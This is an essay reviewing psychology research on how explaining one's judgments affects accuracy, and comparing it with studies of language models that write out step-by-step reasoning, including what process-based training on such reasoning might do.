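Psychologists have long compared people who must explain their judgments with people who don't have to. Explaining might disrupt only the judgment being made and leave the underlying skill intact, or having to explain over a long period might change which skills people develop and keep. The second possibility is the concern when a model is trained on its stated reasoning, but most of the experiments on people test only the first.

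### Describing a face

For a 1990 paper, *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler had people watch a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, and others listed US states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a set of photographs, those who had written a description chose correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

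Later studies found smaller effects. The average was about 12 points in a 2001 review, and even that may have been too high, because studies that found an effect were more likely to be published. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, resolved much of the doubt by having many laboratories run the same experiment with the original video and photographs. Participants watched the 44-second robbery, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. Finally, they chose one of eight faces or said that the robber was not among them.

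The laboratories first ran these tasks in the wrong order because of a mistake in the instructions. Most then repeated the experiment in the intended order. The table shows how much describing the robber reduced the share of correct choices, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| When people described the robber | Original loss | Loss in the replication | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
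| Right after the video, before the crossword | 22 | 4.0 (0.9 to 7.2) | 31 |
| After the crossword, just before seeing the faces | 25 | 16.3 (12.1 to 20.5) | 22 |

The effect is real, and every laboratory found it in the second version. It was much weaker when 20 minutes passed between the description and the choice. The disturbance may fade with time, or describing a fresh memory may do less damage than describing an older one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the delay before the description and the delay after it changed together.

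It is also unclear whether describing a face harms the memory of it. Among people who answered wrongly, those who had written a description were more likely to say that the robber was absent and less likely to pick an innocent face. Describing the robber may have made them more cautious. The robber's photograph was always in the set, so caution could only reduce the number of correct answers. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding sets without the robber to distinguish poorer memory from greater caution.

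### Giving reasons for a preference

In the first of two studies in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Some first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did.

The second study asked 243 students to choose college courses. One group analysed its reasons, another evaluated every feature of every course, and a third did neither. Both kinds of reflection led to choices that matched expert opinion less well. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons can draw attention to features that are poor guides to quality, whereas evaluating every feature can make all the options look about equally good.

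The first of these resembles the worry that a chess model will prefer captures to quiet moves because captures are easier to justify. A student who can easily say that a jam is lumpy, but struggles to say why it tastes good, might mark it down for the lumps.

But a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that opinions formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed. They expect harm because they assume that people usually form satisfactory preferences without analysing their reasons. They also found that people who had done this analysis were later less satisfied with what they chose. Other researchers reported in 1999 and 2003 that reflection lowered agreement with experts. The jam experiment was small, and the support for it comes from related studies rather than a large repeat, so the size of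 the effect is much less certain than for faces.

### Confident wrong reasons

Even when explaining a judgment does not harm it, the explanation can be false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

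Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, they distinguished the contents of the mind, such as feelings, from the processes that produce them, and held that people can observe only the contents. On this view, people asked for their reasons put together a plausible account, much like the language model that said it had carried the 1.

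The main criticism is that the line between content and process is unclear, which makes the claim hard to test. A shopper who looks at each pair in turn might truthfully report that the last one seemed the best made. Its position would then explain why it seemed so, but that impression would still have helped lead to the choice. A review ten years after the paper raised this kind of objection to the idea of a "process" and argued that unambiguous tests are hard to devise. Wilson accepted in 2002 that the original claim had gone too far. The examples still show that people can be confidently wrong about their reasons, but they don't show how often this happens.

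### A wordless skill that fits in a sentence

Hatcheries employ people to sort day-old chicks by sex, which is hard because the visible differences are tiny. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second, and that the trade had a reputation for needing years of practice. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They just see that a chick is male or female, as some chess players say they just see the right move.

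Biederman and Shiffrar asked people with no experience to judge sex from 18 photographs, and these novices did little better than chance. The novices were then told where to find one small structure, and that a rounded bump indicated a male and a flat or hollow surface a female. When they judged the same photographs again, they did about as well as a sample of experts.

A skill can seem impossible to put into words even when a sentence or two would convey most of it. The experts' inability to explain their judgments was poor evidence about whether an explanation existed, because researchers who analysed the task found a rule that beginners could use.

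The instruction taught novices what to look for, but it did not make them professionals. They judged still photographs at leisure, whereas a professional has to hold a live chick, expose the right structure and recognise it at a glance. That speed still had to come from practice. One success also does not show that other skills reduce to a single visible feature. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples before anyone had put those ideas into words.

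### The same tasks given to language models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether tasks that people do worse on when they think in words are also harder for language models that write out their reasoning. They chose six such tasks from psychology and compared models told to reason step by step with models told to answer directly.

In the first, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules, then judged whether a new string fitted the same rules. People can learn to do this well without being able to state the rules. In the second, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five images that all matched one verbal description. In the third, it learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated passes through the list. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, but only the licence plate identified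 every vehicle.

The other three tasks were spotting a contradiction between two statements, working out how much water a glass needs to spill at the same tilt as another, and choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. The table gives results for two of the models. The vehicle scores are the average number of passes needed to get every label right, so lower is better. The contradiction scores come from the largest of three sets of statements, and the apartment scores come from the choices with the clearest winner.

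| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letter rules | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes | 2.3 passes | 6.4 passes |
| Contradictions | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Tilted glasses | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
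| Apartments | 80% | 87% | 81% | 95% |

Written reasoning hurt most models on the letter rules, all six on the faces, and all three on the vehicles. It made no significant difference on the glasses and mostly helped with the apartments. On contradictions, it greatly helped some models and slightly hurt others. Liu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to differences between people and models. For example, a model can reread all the facts about an apartment, while a person has to remember them.

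The most quoted result, a fall of 36.3 percentage points on the letter rules, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7% on problems where GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly. A cleaner measure is the 23.1-point fall in GPT-4o's own score when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues chose the tasks because people find them harder when they think in words, so the results don't measure how often written reasoning hurts in general.

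On the vehicle task, the models had trouble with reasoning because they looked for a general rule when remembering each case worked better, as people tend to do when asked to explain. With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score it would get by following the feature with exceptions. When the researchers firmly told the models to match licence plates, the models did as well with reasoning as without it, so the skill could be put into words.

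Nobody retrained any of these models. GPT-4o could still sort letter strings after reasoning badly about them, and a user could recover the better answer by asking for it directly. The experiment therefore measures how reasoning disrupts performance while the model is answering, and does not directly test what training on the reasoning would do.

Training could remove such a disturbance or make it last. If a model had to write out its reasoning but earned reward only for correct labels, it would have a strong incentive to learn to write about licence plates. A grader who rewarded the reasoning without knowing the labels might prefer the neat general rule and so strengthen the habit that causes the errors.

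### Whether newer models still do worse

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *The Curse of CoT*, which tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles. In each puzzle, a model sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it to a new case. The models were right about 5 percentage points more often when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first.

Explaining caused only part of the loss. When Zheng and colleagues made models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Any text between the examples and the answer seems to weaken the model's use of the examples. But on two sets of puzzles, real reasoning reduced accuracy more than this filler did, so the content of the reasoning mattered too.

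The stated reasons were also often wrong when the answers were right. On one set of puzzles, models worked out the correct rule and applied it correctly only 5.3% of the time, but they gave the right answer 16.7% of the time with written reasoning. The models apparently kept some ability to recognise the pattern without relying on the rule they had written down. For people who read the reasoning to learn how a model solves such puzzles, this mismatch is a bigger problem than the lost accuracy.

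Models trained to reason at length did not clearly avoid the effect. On three of the sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%), while OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%. In a separate test with an artificial language, *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini in what they had learned about the rules.

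Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how reasoning affects associations that more recent models absorb from text, such as linking men's names with careers and women's with family. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, reasoning lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18 but hardly changed that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where reasoning did weaken these associations, the change was welcome because they were prejudices. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it doesn't suppress everything a model has learned without words.

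*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning went with more failures on questions about what other people believe or intend. Hard questions may cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that length itself did some of the harm. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped with some kinds of common-sense question and hurt with others, where a model replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. Written reasoning thus still sometimes reduces accuracy in models from 2026. None of these studies repeated the tasks of Liu and colleagues, so they don't show whether the large drops on letter strings and faces still occur.

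### Being held to account while learning

Studies of accountability resemble training more closely, because participants learn a task over many rounds while expecting to answer for their performance. Participants under process accountability must justify how they reach their judgments, while those under outcome accountability answer only for the accuracy of their judgments. These conditions correspond roughly to process and outcome supervision.

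de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, compared them in three studies of judgments based on several clues. In what they call an elemental task, each clue adds a fixed amount to the right answer. In a configural task, the effect of one clue depends on the others. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, but had no such advantage in configural ones.

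The researchers propose that people can solve an elemental task by working out how much each clue counts and adding up, and that having to justify the process makes them do this more carefully. Adding up clues fails in configural tasks, where people do better by comparing a new case with similar ones they remember. Process accountability did not change that skill. The benefit in elemental tasks varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style. People who scored low on a measure of rational thinking became more consistent when they had to justify themselves.

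Without a group that answered to nobody, a comparison of this kind can't show whether process accountability improved judgments or outcome accountability made them worse. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, included such a group. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as the length of the legs and the number of spots. With each feature *x* scored from 0 to 5, the configural version used the formula

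*y* = (4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄ + 2*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄) / 8.5

Raising the first feature by one point increased the toxicity by about 0.5 if the second and third features were both 0, and by about 6.4 if both were 5. In the elemental version, toxicity depended only on the sum 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄.

In the configural experiment, 144 people made 250 estimates each and were told the right answer after each one. One group had to justify 20 of these estimates, at unpredictable times, well enough for another person to reproduce them. A second group stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third did neither. Everyone then judged new bugs without giving reasons, to test whether the skill itself had changed and not just whether explaining interfered with using it.

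On a scale from 0 to 50, the typical error on the new bugs was 6.2 for people who had justified their estimates, 5.7 for those who had broken them down and 5.5 for the rest. These differences were small enough that the data favoured no effect over an effect by about five to one. Justifying also did not shift people from remembering similar bugs towards adding up features. In the elemental experiment, with 110 people, justifying brought no improvement, although the earlier study would suggest that it should. The quality of the justifications was almost unrelated to accuracy in the configural task, and people mostly mentioned superficial features.

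Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that outcome accountability had lowered performance in the earlier work. However, *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports that a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes, though this again compares the two kinds of accountability with each other.

The bug experiment is the nearest human counterpart to a combined reward. Participants earned money for every accurate estimate, and those who wrote justifications had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if another person could reproduce the estimate from the justification. But they justified only one estimate in twelve, and they kept the money for an accurate estimate even if they justified it poorly, so these rewards gave them little reason to stop using skills they couldn't explain. The experimenters did not test what happens when people earn money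 only for convincing justifications.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2011, that did find harm. Marci DeCaro and colleagues filmed people as they learned to sort items into categories. Filming slowed learning when the categories required people to combine several features in a way that is hard to state as a rule, but not when a simple rule worked. The filmed learners seem to have given up on intuition more often and tried complicated rules. The experimenters didn't ask for reasons or grade any, so the cause was the feeling of being watched. The learners were also beginners, and scrutiny that keeps people from acquiring a skill that is hard to put into words might not take it away from people who already have it.
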